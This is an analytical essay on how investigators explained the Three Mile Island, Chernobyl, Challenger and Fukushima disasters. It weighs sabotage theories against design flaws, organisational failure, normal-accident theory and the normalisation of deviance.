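Both Three Mile Island Alert, which campaigns against the plant, and Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, have supported the later case for sabotage. Sabotage would help the campaigners argue that a reactor is hard to guard, and it would help the blog argue that the technology was not at fault.

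Nobody established for certain why the feedwater stopped. The trouble began in the condensate polishers, tanks of resin that clean the water on its way back to the steam generators. Their outlet valves closed and cut off the flow. The NRC's best guess was that water had got into the compressed-air line that worked the valves, but when its investigators poured 15 gallons of water into the line, the valves stayed open. NASA inspectors, whom the commission had called in, found disconnected wires at five of the eight polisher panels, and the staff could not say who had disconnected them.

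The Atomic Insights blogger thinks that water entered the air line through a temporary hose, and points out that someone must have connected it. But people connect hoses for ordinary reasons. One reader recalled that workers had connected the water and air systems to clear a clogged resin bed, and the night shift was trying to clear one when the accident started. The polishers, which contained the resin beds, had also caused trouble for 18 months. Ten months before the accident, the company was urged to deal with them "before a very serious accident occurs", in an internal memo quoted by Three Mile Island Alert.

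The most striking coincidence is the date. The reactor's first sustained chain reaction was at four in the morning on 28 March 1978, a year to the minute before the accident. The blogger mistakes this for the start of commercial operation, which came nine months later. A reader who claimed to have chosen the time for the log put the accident 37 thousandths of a second after four, but according to the commission's narrative, the first pump stopped 36 seconds after four. That is still within the same minute, and the chance of hitting one particular minute of the year is 1 in 525,600.

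That number exaggerates the evidence, because nobody had singled out this minute beforehand. People looking for a match afterwards could instead have found one with the day the plant first supplied electricity, the day it entered service or the anniversary of some protest. A saboteur who cared about the anniversary would also have had to make the polishers fail on time while colleagues were working on them. The match is still odd, but Keeley would expect even a correct explanation to leave some errant data like this unexplained.

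*The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident, opened 12 days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Atomic Insights' *Did Sabotage Start TMI accident?* lists similarities between the two, including a loss of feedwater, a stuck relief valve, a misleadingly high water level and operators who stop the emergency cooling. The film could resemble the accident simply because both resembled earlier incidents. Its technical advisers were engineers who had turned against the industry, and engineers already knew about such events. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants built by the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. At one of them, Davis-Besse in Ohio, the water level had misled operators into interfering with the emergency cooling in September 1977.

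At Davis-Besse, too, someone suggested sabotage after investigators found a relay missing from the relief valve's circuit. Three Mile Island Alert reports that the manufacturer eventually decided somebody had probably borrowed the relay for another part of the plant.

The same managers had failed to check the valves, control the tags and fix the polishers, so these faults were related. This weakens the blogger's broader argument that so many misplaced parts could hardly result from unrelated accidents. A single saboteur is harder to reconcile with the facts because, as another reader pointed out, the suspicious acts spanned several departments, including chemistry, maintenance and operations. The blogger does not accuse the operators of cutting the cooling on purpose, and thinks that whoever started the accident probably did not intend to destroy the core. Sabotage would then explain how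 the accident started and why one safeguard failed, but the rest would still be organisational failure.

The blogger had first raised the subject in Atomic Insights' *Was Three Mile Island an accident?* (2013), after seeing a video whose speaker also claimed that the reactor was never damaged. The blogger rejects that claim and rightly complains that the commission was not curious enough about how the accident began. But after 35 years the case for sabotage still consisted of opportunities and coincidences, with no suspect, and a forgotten step in the test remains the best explanation for the closed valves.

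Prosecutors did establish deliberate wrongdoing at the plant, though it was not sabotage. In 1984 its operator, Metropolitan Edison, pleaded guilty to one criminal charge and did not contest six others, in a case about leak tests manipulated in the months before the accident.

### Could better managers have prevented it?

Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned that operators needed clearer instructions for the situation seen at Davis-Besse. The commission that investigated the accident concluded that heeding this warning could have prevented it. The plant's own procedures required operators to close the backup valve if the pipe behind the relief valve grew hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been much hotter than that for weeks, but they had left the backup valve open.

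A 1974 government study had shown that small leaks were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which the NRC concentrated, and could do as much damage. By the time of the accident, American reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and the commission concluded that an accident like this should have been expected in that time.

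There was much less evidence about sabotage. The commission's staff tallied the causes of 40 earlier reactor accidents, too few to give a reliable base rate for a rare cause. If sabotage caused one reactor accident in a hundred, a list of 40 would include no cases of it about two-thirds of the time.

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had written a paper for the commission, thought that blaming operators and managers missed the underlying problem. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in complex ways, so small failures can combine in sequences that nobody planned for and operators cannot see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly forces the next and leaves little time to think. A nuclear plant has both properties, whereas a dam is only tightly coupled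 and a university is only complex. Perrow called the accidents that result from this combination "normal accidents" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent.

Adding safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. For example, Metropolitan Edison had installed the misleading light for the relief valve after the valve stuck open a year before the accident. Perrow also saw a dilemma in managing such a plant. Its complexity requires operators who are free to improvise, but its tight coupling requires them to follow procedures strictly, and he thought no organisation could do both. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power.

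If Perrow is right, investigators will often find carelessness that made little difference, because a careful organisation would eventually have had an accident too. His theory also implies that a saboteur who only wants to cause a nuisance in a tightly coupled plant may set off a catastrophe, just as a forgetful fitter may.

Three Mile Island was Perrow's leading example, but it may not be a good one. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explain the accident well enough. The combination of faults was foreseeable, because most of it had already happened at Davis-Besse, and an engineer had written down what it would do at full power. Perrow himself came to think that most of the famous disasters of the 1980s were banal cases of leaders not trying very hard. His theory is also hard to test, because he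 offered no measure of complexity or coupling, and a plant with a long safe record may just not have had its accident yet.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to have escaped Perrow's dilemma. They spent time with air traffic controllers, the staff of a nuclear plant and the crews of aircraft carriers, who land jets on a short, crowded deck with remarkably few accidents. On the carriers, officers gave orders in the usual way when things were quiet, but in busy periods whoever knew most made the decisions, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, and their superiors rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes. This work, which became known as high-reliability theory, shows that an organisation can combine strict discipline with room to improvise, at least for a time. The researchers chose organisations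 that had not had a disaster, so their work cannot show that such habits prevent every disaster.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear weapons command because it looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory, with strict discipline, plenty of money and no accidental nuclear war. He found a long series of near misses in its archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring made the wrong alarm ring at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

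Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. He added that organisations learn less from near misses than high-reliability theorists hoped, because people conceal errors to protect themselves and their units. La Porte objected that the theories were not really rivals, since his group had never claimed that accidents could be ruled out. The command's decades without an accidental detonation are also some evidence for high-reliability theory. Still, Duluth shows that a defence against saboteurs can cause an accident. Sagan later argued that even hiring more guards can backfire, since any of them might be an insider threat. If one guard in a thousand would turn traitor, a force of 100 has almost a 10% chance of including at least one.

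The sociologist John Downer described another way a careful organisation can fail. In 1988 part of the roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and a flight attendant was swept out and died. The aircraft's designers had expected any crack in the fuselage to stay small enough to release the pressure safely, but many tiny cracks had joined up. In a 2011 article, Downer called this an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a belief that was reasonable when engineers held it but turned out to be false. Such an accident can happen without complexity or tight coupling. Unlike a normal accident, which depends on an unlikely combination of faults, it tends to happen again until engineers correct the belief, so investigating it is especially worthwhile.

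The operators at Three Mile Island also acted on the false belief that a high level in the pressuriser meant plenty of water in the reactor. This belief was reasonable for them because they had learned it in training, but much less so for Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, which had both investigated Davis-Besse and had not told the operators what they found.

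## Chernobyl: from a search for saboteurs to a flawed design

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button for the fourth reactor. The reactor exploded about six seconds later. Two workers died that day, and about thirty people had died within a few months. The fire spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, the staff had acted on a false belief about their reactor that people elsewhere in the industry could have corrected.

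Soviet investigators first looked for saboteurs. The government then told the world that the operators had broken the rules. In 1992, an international group of experts finally attributed the accident mainly to the reactor's design and the organisations that had tolerated it.

### The KGB's search

Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, reached the station almost at once. They questioned the night shift, construction workers and guards about a possible intruder, while a colleague blocked telephone calls to stop the news getting out. Bykhov (1986), the head of the KGB in Kyiv, sent Moscow the first report, *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP*. He supposed that a cooling circuit had burst and promised to report the cause of the explosion later.

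*Chornobylske dosie KGB* ("The KGB's Chernobyl File"; Bazhan, Kohut and Boriak, 2020) contains KGB files that cover much of what followed. By the next morning, 67 agents and 56 other informants were helping to check whether someone had attacked the reactor. The suspects included people the KGB already kept files on.

The officers tested four explanations: sabotage, operator error, poor design or construction, and a technical cause that the designers had not foreseen. On 28 April the officers told Moscow that hydrogen might have collected in the control rods' cooling system and exploded when the operators pressed the shutdown button. This theory was wrong, but it already linked the explosion to the button.

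Some of the early reasons for dismissing sabotage were poor. On 28 April two physicists in Kyiv ruled it out because the reactor's safety systems were reliably duplicated, but the same reasoning would have ruled out an accident. On 7 May KGB technicians estimated from the damage that the explosion had the force of 50 to 60 tonnes of TNT. An intruder could hardly have carried in that much explosive, but four days later the general in charge of the Ukrainian KGB's team put the force at a few tonnes. In any case, an insider who knew how to make the reactor destroy itself would not have needed explosives.

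The interviews and records were stronger evidence. By about 10 May investigators had questioned 135 people, listened to recordings of the staff's telephone calls and examined the instrument readings. They found that the operators had broken rules while trying to complete a test the chief engineer had approved. Two of the men at the controls, Alexander Akimov and Leonid Toptunov, were dying of radiation sickness. Foreign intelligence had produced no sign of a plot either. The KGB gave up the idea of an attack at about this time, though on 8 May its officers were again checking for hostile intent after something damaged the hoses draining water from beneath the reactor.

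Searching for saboteurs was reasonable, although the news site LB.ua, in *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction*, calls it strange because the KGB had been reporting defects at the station for years. Defects don't rule out sabotage, and checking for it took little effort compared with the harm of missing an attacker who might strike another reactor. The officers also tested the rival explanations at the same time and dropped sabotage within two weeks, whereas the FBI never looked for it at Three Mile Island.

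The KGB's earlier warnings anticipated the disaster less closely than they now seem to. *KGB Report on Construction Flaws at Chernobyl* (Andropov, 1979) told the Communist Party's Central Committee about misaligned pillars, gaps in the concrete and damaged waterproofing that builders had buried on a deputy director's orders. These faults were at the second reactor and had nothing to do with the explosion at the fourth. *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations* (Samoilov, 1983) came closer. Samoilov ranked Chernobyl among the three most dangerous Soviet nuclear plants, but his main fear was that a large pipe would burst at a reactor with no protective shell around it. *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko* (Turko, 1984), by a KGB colonel, repeated that fear and added that design flaws and broken rules could cause serious accidents. Neither man mentioned that the shutdown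 system could be dangerous.

The KGB had its own reasons for preferring an accident as the explanation. In 1986 it was using 90 agents and 119 other informants to protect the station, so successful sabotage would have been primarily its failure. Its chairman still had to explain why it had not foreseen the accident. In *On Measures to Strengthen the Counter-Intelligence Work at Atomic Energy Units* (1986), an order of 30 August, he wrote that officers had "painstakingly investigated" sabotage. He admitted that they had earlier neglected signs of danger in the design because leading scientists had assured them that the reactor was absolutely reliable.

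### How a shutdown could cause an explosion

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet type called the RBMK. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which are much more likely to split other atoms if they are slowed down first. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons. Water flows past the fuel to carry away heat and absorbs some of the neutrons.

Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons. If some of the water boils, more neutrons survive and the chain reaction speeds up, producing more heat and more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles "voids" and use "reactivity" for how strongly the chain reaction tends to grow or die away.

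void coefficient = change in reactivity ÷ change in the steam's share of the coolant

A positive void coefficient means that boiling speeds up the reaction. In most Western reactors the coefficient is negative, because the cooling water also slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens as the water boils away.

The danger of a positive coefficient depends on its size. A small fraction of the neutrons, written β, emerge seconds late, and this delay gives people and machines time to control the reactor. If reactivity rises by more than β, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and the power can multiply in a fraction of a second. According to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), losing all the water from an RBMK with fresh fuel would have lowered its reactivity by 2β. With the mixture of old and new fuel used in normal operation, the same loss would have raised it by 4β to 5β.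 The design documents gave the void coefficient as negative in both conditions.

The operators rarely saw this danger. Fuel absorbs more neutrons as it gets hotter, and in normal running this effect outweighed the steam's tendency to raise power, so a rise in power tended to correct itself. On the night of the accident, at low power and with most of the control rods out, the steam had the stronger effect. After years of running the reactor at high power, the operators would have believed it was stable.

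The second flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. The graphite kept water out of the channel, which made the rod more effective. When operators raised a rod all the way, its graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. When the rod started down again, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, a shutdown at first sped up the reaction in the lower part of the core. The rods took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

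A few fully raised rods would have made little difference, because the others would have started absorbing neutrons at once. The rules therefore required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, a quantity called the operating reactivity margin. But an operator who didn't know about the graphite could easily think, mistakenly, that this limit only kept enough rods in place to control the reactor, and that every rod he raised was one more he could drop in an emergency. Viktor Bryukhanov, the station's director, later said of the limit, "I did not know why there were restrictions".

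The margin was also hard to check. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. At low power the operators could not use the instruments inside the core, and those outside could not show whether the reaction was concentrated at the top or the bottom. The IAEA's advisers wrote that an operator in these conditions might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying mainly on experience and intuition, and that Chernobyl's staff had little or no experience of operating the reactor this way.

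The test was meant to show whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps until the diesel generators started. It was planned for a thermal power of 700 to 1,000 megawatts. Beforehand, the power fell almost to zero, and the operators could raise it only to 200 megawatts, about 6% of the maximum, by withdrawing control rods. The margin was down to between six and eight rods. At 1:23:04 the operators cut off the steam to the turbine. The pumps it was driving slowed, less water flowed through the core, and more of it turned to steam. The operators pressed the shutdown button 36 seconds later, but the reactor exploded when the rods had moved only about a third of the way in.

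### What the Politburo heard, and what Vienna heard

On 3 July Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's commission of inquiry, presented its findings to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. According to the session's working notes, CPSU Politburo (1986), he called the staff's mistakes the key cause. But he also described the positive void coefficient and the rods that could briefly make matters worse. He said RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous" and foreign inspectors would ostracise them. He proposed that the country start no new ones.

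In *Top Secret Chernobyl*, Savranskaya (2020) takes this as proof that Soviet leaders knew by July that the design was at fault. They did, although Shcherbina also told them that the two causes were "not equivalent" and ranked the staff's errors above the design.

The participants spent the rest of the session arguing about who was to blame. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building had developed the reactor, while the Ministry of Energy ran the station. Alexander Meshkov, a deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Gorbachev accused him of defending his professional pride. One of the designers had told the commission that a pump might have failed, but investigators found all the pumps in place. Valery Legasov, a chemist from the institute that had advised on the reactor, admitted that its weak spot had been known for 15 years.

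The designers also made the excuse that nobody could build automatic protection against every mistake by the staff, or against intentional acts. Shcherbina replied that they had to. He was right to treat the two problems together. If a few wrong moves at the controls could destroy the reactor, then either a careless or a malicious operator could do it, and the same automatic shutdown could have stopped both.

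Seven weeks later, Legasov led the Soviet delegation to a meeting of international experts in Vienna. The delegation disclosed a good deal, including the positive void coefficient, but presented the accident as an unlikely coincidence of rule violations. It listed six serious mistakes by the staff and argued that avoiding any one of them would have prevented the accident. This was a weak reason to blame the operators, because different control rods would also have prevented it.

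The IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, INSAG, largely accepted the Soviet account in its first report, INSAG-1, that September. The group later conceded that it had found the account plausible and had not tried to develop alternatives. It had also been unable to examine whether the rules themselves made sense. Soviet experts did not publicly acknowledge the effect of the graphite until 1987. That year a Soviet court convicted five of the station's managers and supervisors and a government inspector, but no designer stood trial. LB.ua puts the sentences at up to ten years.

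### INSAG changes its mind

By 1992 the group had two new Soviet studies and much more analysis from other countries. Its second report, INSAG-7, withdrew several of the charges against the operators. For example, INSAG-1 had said the rules forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, but there had been no such rule. The Politburo's notes support this correction, since Shcherbina mentioned in July 1986 that the authorities had "now" introduced such a rule.

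INSAG also reported that engineers had noticed the effect of the graphite in 1983, while starting up an RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. The chief designer's organisation told other institutes and promised changes, but did not make them before the accident. Many people in the industry thought the necessary conditions would never occur. INSAG now thought pressing the shutdown button might well have been the decisive step in destroying the reactor.

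The group still faulted the staff for letting the margin fall far below the limit and for going ahead with the test at a power well below the one in their plan. But it now saw their conduct as part of a wider failure of safety culture, which is the priority that an organisation's habits and incentives give to safety in practice. INSAG had introduced this term in its 1986 report, where it mostly criticised the station. In 1992 it extended the criticism to the designers, ministries and regulators, who had failed to pass on what they learned from earlier incidents.

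There was plenty of evidence of "poor safety culture" besides the accident itself. Without such evidence, the phrase can be an empty explanation. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the Energy Ministry's governing board had not once discussed the safety of nuclear stations since 1983, and that the country had no training centre for RBMK operators. Bryukhanov received double pay for meeting the station's electricity quota, and he had not heard of a similar incident at an RBMK near Leningrad in 1975.

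Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, thought INSAG still blamed the staff too much. He had survived a very high dose of radiation and gone to prison for his part in the accident. In a 1995 magazine article, *Why INSAG has still got it wrong*, he objected that the group still criticised the operators after accepting that the reactor broke Soviet design standards. He argued that the operators could not have been expected to make up for faults nobody had told them about, and that a shutdown system has to work in whatever state they have left the reactor. If a low margin was so dangerous, he argued, the designers should have provided an alarm or an automatic shutdown.

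Dyatlov had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but most of the argument is sound. Drivers who brake too late are careless, but they cannot be expected to know that the brake pedal will first make the car accelerate. The argument is weaker on the decision to continue the test. The staff knew that the margin had a limit, even if they didn't know the reason for it, and they knew that they were far from the planned power. Stopping would have been sensible at any reactor. They were careless in a fairly ordinary way, and at a better-designed reactor this would probably have led only to a failed test.

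### Whom the explanations protected

Blaming saboteurs would have suited almost everyone except the KGB and the guards. An American chemical company and the US Navy both did so after disasters in the same decade. The Soviet security service was already looking for a saboteur, but the investigators, to their credit, did not invent one.

Blaming the operators was nearly as convenient. It protected the designers and the ministries, and it allowed the other RBMKs to keep running, because replacing careless staff is much cheaper than replacing reactors. Akimov and Toptunov were dead and could not defend themselves. Blaming the design later also benefited some people. Nikolai Shteynberg, who chaired the Soviet commission most critical of the design, had been an engineer at Chernobyl.

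Motives like these cannot show that an explanation is false. The repairs are better evidence, because engineers had to base them on what they thought was wrong. In July 1986 Shcherbina announced that at least 30 rods would stay 1.2 metres inside the core, almost exactly the depth of the water that the graphite had pushed out. Other changes added fixed absorbers and altered the fuel. None of these changes was needed to improve the operators' discipline. The government was correcting the design more than seven weeks before its delegation in Vienna blamed the staff.

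The secrecy was often deliberate, but that does not make the explosion deliberate. Designers who knew about the graphite and postponed the repair were negligent if they believed the danger would never arise, and reckless if they suspected it might. Either way, they wanted the reactor to keep working. Unlike saboteurs, people who hide a defect usually hope it will never cause harm.

The account given in Vienna, however, left out the rods' flaw. The commission had described the flaw to the Politburo seven weeks earlier, with Legasov in the room, so the omission is hard to explain as an oversight. If the delegation left it out to mislead foreign experts, it deceived them deliberately, although the accident itself was unintended. The earlier secrecy did more physical harm. Every RBMK in the country had the same kind of rods, and their operators did not know what the shutdown button could do.

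## Challenger and Fukushima: organisations that discounted known warnings

The people responsible for the space shuttle *Challenger* and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station were better informed than Chernobyl's operators. They had measured or calculated the danger themselves and decided to carry on while they studied it further.

*Man-Made Disasters* (1978), by the British sociologist Barry Turner, is the classic account of how capable people miss warnings. Turner read 84 official reports on accidents in Britain and found that most of the disasters had an "incubation period", sometimes lasting years, when facts accumulated that contradicted what everyone believed about the danger. Nobody put these facts together, although someone usually knew each one.

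One of Turner's cases was a crash at Hixon in Staffordshire in 1968. An express train hit a road transporter carrying a 120-ton transformer over a level crossing, and eleven people died. The automatic barriers gave 24 seconds' warning, but the transporter needed about a minute to cross. The haulage firm had complained to the railway after a near miss at another crossing 14 months earlier, but the railway had not taken the complaint seriously. Turner thought organisations were prone to ignoring warnings because their members share assumptions about which dangers matter and dismiss complaints from outsiders. He thought they also tended to work hard on a familiar problem while a worse one grew.

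Turner relied on inquiries by people who already knew which facts had mattered. Before a disaster, those facts are mixed with many others that turn out to be irrelevant. His account also works best when nobody has all the relevant information, but by 1985 quite a few people at NASA had most of it.

### The O-rings

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its booster rockets, past two rubber O-rings that should have sealed it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the problem back to 1977. That year, a test by Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, showed that pressure inside the rocket bent the joint open, although the designers had expected it to squeeze the joint shut. The rings therefore had to spring outwards in a fraction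 of a second to follow the moving metal.

Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, objected to the design. Thiokol thought the gap was too small to matter. In 1982 Marshall formally accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, so a leak past the first could destroy the shuttle. But managers at both organisations still considered the second ring a backup in nearly all circumstances.

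Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. When it did, the managers found reasons to keep flying.

| Launch | Temperature of the joints | What inspectors found | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Did not mention it at the next flight's readiness review |
| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion of first rings in two joints | Calculated a maximum possible erosion and accepted it |
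| January 1985 | 53°F | Soot past the first ring in several joints, and heat damage to a second ring | Judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A first ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed, and the second had eroded | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for every flight |

In 1984 engineers calculated that gas could erode no more than 0.090 inches of an O-ring. A laboratory test had shown that an O-ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so the margin was about 5%. In April 1985, an O-ring lost 0.171 inches.

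Thiokol and Marshall blamed an inadequate leak test, in which technicians pumped air between the rings before launch, so they raised the pressure. Both organisations knew that the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings, and that the holes let in jets of hot gas. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first increase in pressure and to 88% after the second. The organisations kept the stronger test because a weaker one could miss a ring that did not seal.

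Some of Thiokol's engineers were by now alarmed. In July 1985 one of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned his vice-president of "a catastrophe of the highest order", with loss of life. The company set up a task force. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager who worked with it, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others in the company were delaying the work by every possible means. By then, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying.

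### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers learned that forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. The coldest rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiff and slow to spring back. In a Thiokol test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with metal that was moving away from it. A ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

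Testimony to the Rogers Commission describes the argument that followed. In a telephone conference that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F.

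Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot from the coldest flight, and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, sketched the joint for them again. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without the engineers to recommend launching. When NASA asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. Lund later said that they had ended up trying to prove that the rocket would fail, when normally they had to show that it was ready.

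The flight records linked cold to booster damage more strongly than the managers' comparison showed. The managers had compared only the flights with damage in the joints between the booster's segments, and these were scattered between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times.

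The leak test explains part of this, because the first nine flights were all warm and had the gentler test. But six of the 15 later flights had damage, again including the four coldest. That would happen by chance about once in 90 times. Anyone with the flight records could have drawn the graph in an afternoon, but nobody did, which is the sort of failure Turner described.

### Gamblers or rule-followers?

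Many people concluded that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled to keep to a demanding schedule. The Rogers Commission reported that NASA had flown nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Some workers at the launch site were working 72 hours a week or more, and technicians were taking parts from one shuttle to repair another. The commission found no sign that anyone outside NASA had pressed for this particular launch, but it concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds to please a major customer. The House Committee on Science and Technology thought that Congress had helped to create the pressure.

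The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette because managers treated each success as evidence that the next flight would be safe. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023), an essay on judging unlikely disasters, NASA's management told the commission it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that 24 flights in a row would succeed. The shuttle's 24 successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', which made them very weak evidence for the managers' figure.

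The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first accepted the account of Challenger as a gamble. She was looking for a case of organisational misconduct, and NASA seemed to have "amoral, calculating managers", she told Columbia Magazine (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study of the 'Normalization of Deviance'*). But after 13 months of research, she found that the three most controversial violations of NASA's rules had not been violations (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). For example, when Mulloy "waived" the launch constraint, he was using a formal NASA procedure in which a signed document allowed an exception after an extra review.

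Vaughan found that "acceptable risk", the phrase that had astonished Feynman, was standard wording. It also appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle, because NASA required engineers to decide whether the risks remaining after all their precautions were acceptable. This is good evidence against a deliberate gamble. If managers had been making excuses for the O-rings, the phrase should have appeared mostly on the O-ring charts. Vaughan also found that the engineers who opposed the launch had prepared the earlier analyses that justified flying. Boisjoly, one of those engineers, told the commission that some test results had made him comfortable about flying in normal conditions.

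Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, meaning that people gradually came to accept warning signs as routine. Engineers would find damage, treat it as a sign of danger, analyse it and decide that it was within limits. The next successful flight made that decision a precedent. Both managers and engineers took tight budgets and deadlines for granted, so neither group thought it odd to postpone a repair. Information about how serious the problem was also got lost as reports moved up the hierarchy, even when nobody was trying to hide it. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol's 18-page analysis of the coldest flight reached headquarters as a single chart that did not mention temperature.

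One telephone call fits Vaughan's account particularly well. Late on 27 January, Mulloy rang Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme, to warn him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. He did not mention the O-rings. The launch rules covered the weather at sea but set no limit for the temperature of the joints. If Mulloy had been determined to launch whatever the risk, he would probably not have volunteered another reason for delay. He seems to have thought that the argument with Thiokol was over and that he had no duty to report it.

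But Vaughan sometimes goes too far in correcting the commission. She complains that it misrepresented a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, because he had called "no change" to the design unacceptable, not the design itself. That distinction is thin, since leaving a design alone is unacceptable only if something is badly wrong with it. Vaughan also treats Boisjoly's word "catastrophe" as a routine label from NASA's system for classifying failures. But in the same memo he wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which that system did not require him to do.

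Managers also broke some of the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but Marshall had not done so. Under Marshall's own definition, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint for six flights before *Challenger*, and hot gas reached the rings on five of them.

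Perrow thought that complex systems would have accidents however well people ran them, but he did not consider *Challenger* that kind of accident. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he objected that Vaughan had explained the launch decision by culture rather than power, when managers had overruled the engineers because they had the power to do so. This criticism is strongest for the final night, when the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal and said so. A habit of accepting damage may explain why the managers demanded so much proof of danger, but not why they made the decision without the engineers.

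The loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 supported Vaughan's theory. *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth because a piece of foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to think of it as a maintenance problem. In a new preface to *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan (2015) discusses how similar the two decisions were. Different managers had made the same kind of mistake, which suggests that the *Challenger* disaster was not simply the fault of the particular people in charge. The *Columbia* case does not refute Perrow, since the new managers had much the same power and worked under similar pressure.

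Hindsight makes the Challenger disaster look easier to prevent than it was. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that preventing it would have meant attending to every warning that looked as serious as the one about the O-rings. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Could you have stopped Chernobyl?*, replies that no other warning was as serious. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for most of 1985. According to Vaughan, more than 700 parts of the shuttle had the same criticality rating as the boosters, and its brakes and tyres were also causing concern. But by the night of 27 January 1986, only the O-rings had led a contractor, Thiokol, to advise against launching, and Thiokol had at first suggested waiting just until the next afternoon.

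### A 15.7-metre wave

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors that were running shut down safely, and diesel generators powered the cooling. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami swept over the site, which stood 10 metres above sea level, and flooded most of the generators and electrical equipment. This was a common-cause failure, as at Three Mile Island, and three reactor cores melted.

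The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had designed its defences for a tsunami of about six metres. But in 2002 a government panel of earthquake experts had warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. In March 2008 engineers working for TEPCO calculated that such a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant.

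That June, staff took the 15.7-metre estimate to Sakae Muto, a senior executive in TEPCO's nuclear division. They told him a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. On 31 July he decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method behind the estimate, which would take several years, and TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime. It gave the nuclear regulator the estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

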